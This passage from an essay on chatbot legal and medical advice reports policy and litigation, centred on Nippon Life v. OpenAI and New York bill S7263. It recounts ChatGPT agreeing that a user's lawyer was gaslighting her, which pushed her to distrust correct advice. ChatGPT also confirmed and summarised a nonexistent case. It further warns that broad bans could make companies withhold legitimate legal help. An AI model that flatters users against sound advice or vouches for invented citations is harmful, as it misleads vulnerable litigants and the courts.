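Courts could also screen documents when people file them. Liu and colleagues point to a project by Stanford and Los Angeles County that screens default judgments for defects. A clerk who spots an invented case in a tenant's filing that day could let the tenant correct it before the landlord's lawyer spends billable hours on it. The court would need to keep the original filing date for any document flagged by mistake, or the screening could make people miss deadlines.

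Better public data would help both people and software, and Liu and colleagues argue for free access to all case law. Canada's CanLII comes closer to this, but it doesn't allow automated access, so people can look up cases by hand but open-source checking software can't. Free data won't help people who don't know they need to check. Liu and colleagues found that court guides for self-represented litigants, such as New Jersey's from December 2024, don't mention AI. They want the guides to explain the risk, the possible penalties and how to verify a citation.

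Some errors come from facts the user left out, which neither checking nor better data can supply. A chatbot can prevent some of these errors by asking, for example, which state a tenant lives in and when she received the eviction papers. But she may not know that a notice taped to her door can count as delivery, and someone in pain may not answer a long list of questions. Developers should therefore design the chatbot to ask first about the facts that would change its advice.

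A system can refer urgent cases to a person. This works best for medical emergencies, where an ambulance is usually available, but the software has to detect the emergency first, which ChatGPT Health didn't always do. Referral is harder in law because legal aid offices already turn people away. Liu and colleagues suggest that a weak model should decline legal questions or pass important ones to a more advanced model. Passing them on would help people who can't find a lawyer, if the company is willing to pay for the better model.

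### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Courts expect people to check what they file, whoever or whatever wrote it. A lawsuit in Chicago is about whether the chatbot's maker is also responsible. The plaintiff is an insurance company, Nippon Life (2026), and most of what follows is its version of events.

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the company in January 2024 and gave up any further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he replied that it could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion that ChatGPT had drafted.

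The judge denied her motion about three weeks later, ruling that "second thoughts" were no reason to reopen the lawsuit. She then added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit and filed dozens more documents. One cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, but no such decision exists at the cited place in the law reports. When someone asked ChatGPT whether it knew the case, it said it did and summarised it, so asking the chatbot to confirm a citation is no substitute for looking it up.

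Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, aiding her misuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss Nippon Life's case, arguing that the complaint should be directed at people who misuse ChatGPT (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). It also argues that ChatGPT predicts words and can't have the knowledge or intent that two of the claims require (Kalish, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, 2026). Nippon Life answers that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI is responsible for its product and showed intent through the way it trained the model. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

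Kalish thinks a friend without a licence who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. But Nippon Life bases its licensing claim on a nineteenth-century statute written for unlicensed individuals, and did not invoke a 1917 Illinois law that bans corporations from providing legal services. If it loses, the reason may be its choice of statute, which would leave the broader licensing question open.

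The invented case caused little of the harm, because Dela Torre filed it in April 2025, after she had fired her lawyers and lost her motion. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the underlying failure was one of design, unrelated to hallucination. A test that counted only false citations would have missed the most serious problem, which was that the chatbot encouraged her to distrust her own lawyer's correct advice.

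A victory for Nippon Life would also not help Dela Torre, since the money would go to her opponent. It could even discourage developers from monitoring conversations. Nippon Life argues, among other things, that OpenAI knew about her chats because it monitors conversations. If courts accept that argument, a developer that looks for dangerous legal advice takes on more legal risk than one that doesn't.

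A lawsuit by an injured user is a better way to compensate victims. The Florida man with the embolism, a pastor, has sued OpenAI in a California state court. He alleges that ChatGPT's advice caused him to delay care, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. If he wins, he receives the damages, but he has to prove that earlier care would have reduced his injury.

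Companies can also try to shift responsibility through their terms of use. Nippon Life alleges that OpenAI changed its terms on 29 October 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Such a rule doesn't stop the chatbot from giving that advice, and Escher and colleagues found that newer models from several companies give it more often than older ones.

### Why general chatbots escape medical device rules

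American law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. OpenAI's terms rule out both uses, which helps keep ChatGPT outside device regulation. But regulators can infer intended use from a company's marketing, so a product sold specifically for health questions is harder to keep outside the rules than a general chatbot that answers such questions.

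This approach fits poorly with how people use chatbots. The risk to someone with chest pain depends on what the chatbot answers, and is the same whether or not the company meant it to give medical advice.

### New York's proposal

Some legislators want to restrict the advice itself. In April 2025, New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced a bill, S7263, to bar chatbots from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The bill covered law, medicine and many other professions, and would have let users sue for damages. Gonzalez (2026) argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that someone who poses as a doctor and makes a patient ill is criminally liable, and that the same standard should apply to chatbots.

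The Senate narrowed the bill in May 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would prohibit operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not be a defence. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day, but the text no longer gives users a right to sue. It also exempts developers that license their technology to another operator. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists no later action.

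Reports from early 2026 that New York might ban chatbots from giving legal advice describe the first version of the bill. Under the amended version, a chatbot that gave a tenant the wrong deadline would probably not break any rule as long as it didn't pose as a lawyer.

### Whom a ban would protect, and whom it would hurt

Professionals are licensed because clients often can't judge the quality of what they get, and the case for restricting AI advice rests on the same reason. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court described the limits on who may represent someone in court as protection from the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders", as Kalish recounts. A tenant who can't check a chatbot's answer needs that protection as much as a client did then.

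Bad advice also costs other people money. A lawyer who defends employers told Strom that cases brought by self-represented people, most of whom she suspects of using AI, cost about 10% to 15% more to defend. That is one lawyer's estimate, and some of the extra cost may come from valid claims that people would not have brought without AI.

A committee of the New York State Bar Association backed the first version of New York's bill but wanted it narrowed, objecting that it also covered professions such as interior design (*Memorandum in Support*, 2026). The committee recommended starting with the areas of greatest danger, as Nevada, Utah and Illinois did with mental health. New York's legislature took a similar approach in June 2026 by passing a separate bill to restrict what chatbots may discuss with minors about mental health, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To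 Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

The main argument against a broad ban is that companies would respond by disabling anything close to legal help. The lawyer Oliver Roberts, in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), predicts that self-represented litigants would suffer most and that lawyers might profit. Roberts runs an AI company, so he has an interest in the outcome, but Liu and colleagues raise a similar concern about court penalties. If sanctions keep rising, litigants who still can't verify citations may give up on AI, while lawyers continue to use it with the databases they already pay for.

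The argument is strongest for ordinary civil cases, where most people who lost access to the chatbot would have nobody else to ask. It is weaker for someone in a suicidal crisis, because a chatbot that isn't allowed to counsel them can still connect them to a helpline. A ban on impersonation does little harm in either case, since no one needs a chatbot to pretend to be a lawyer.

A legislature could also allow chatbots to give advice and regulate its quality. It could require large developers to publish their severe error rates for housing and emergency questions, broken down by users' language and other characteristics, and let injured users sue a company that released a chatbot after the chatbot failed the company's own test. Small organisations would need a lighter rule or public money for testing. People's Law School could hardly pay experts to grade 3,000 answers for every group it serves,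 and a rule that forced it to shut down Beagle+ would leave its users with general chatbots.
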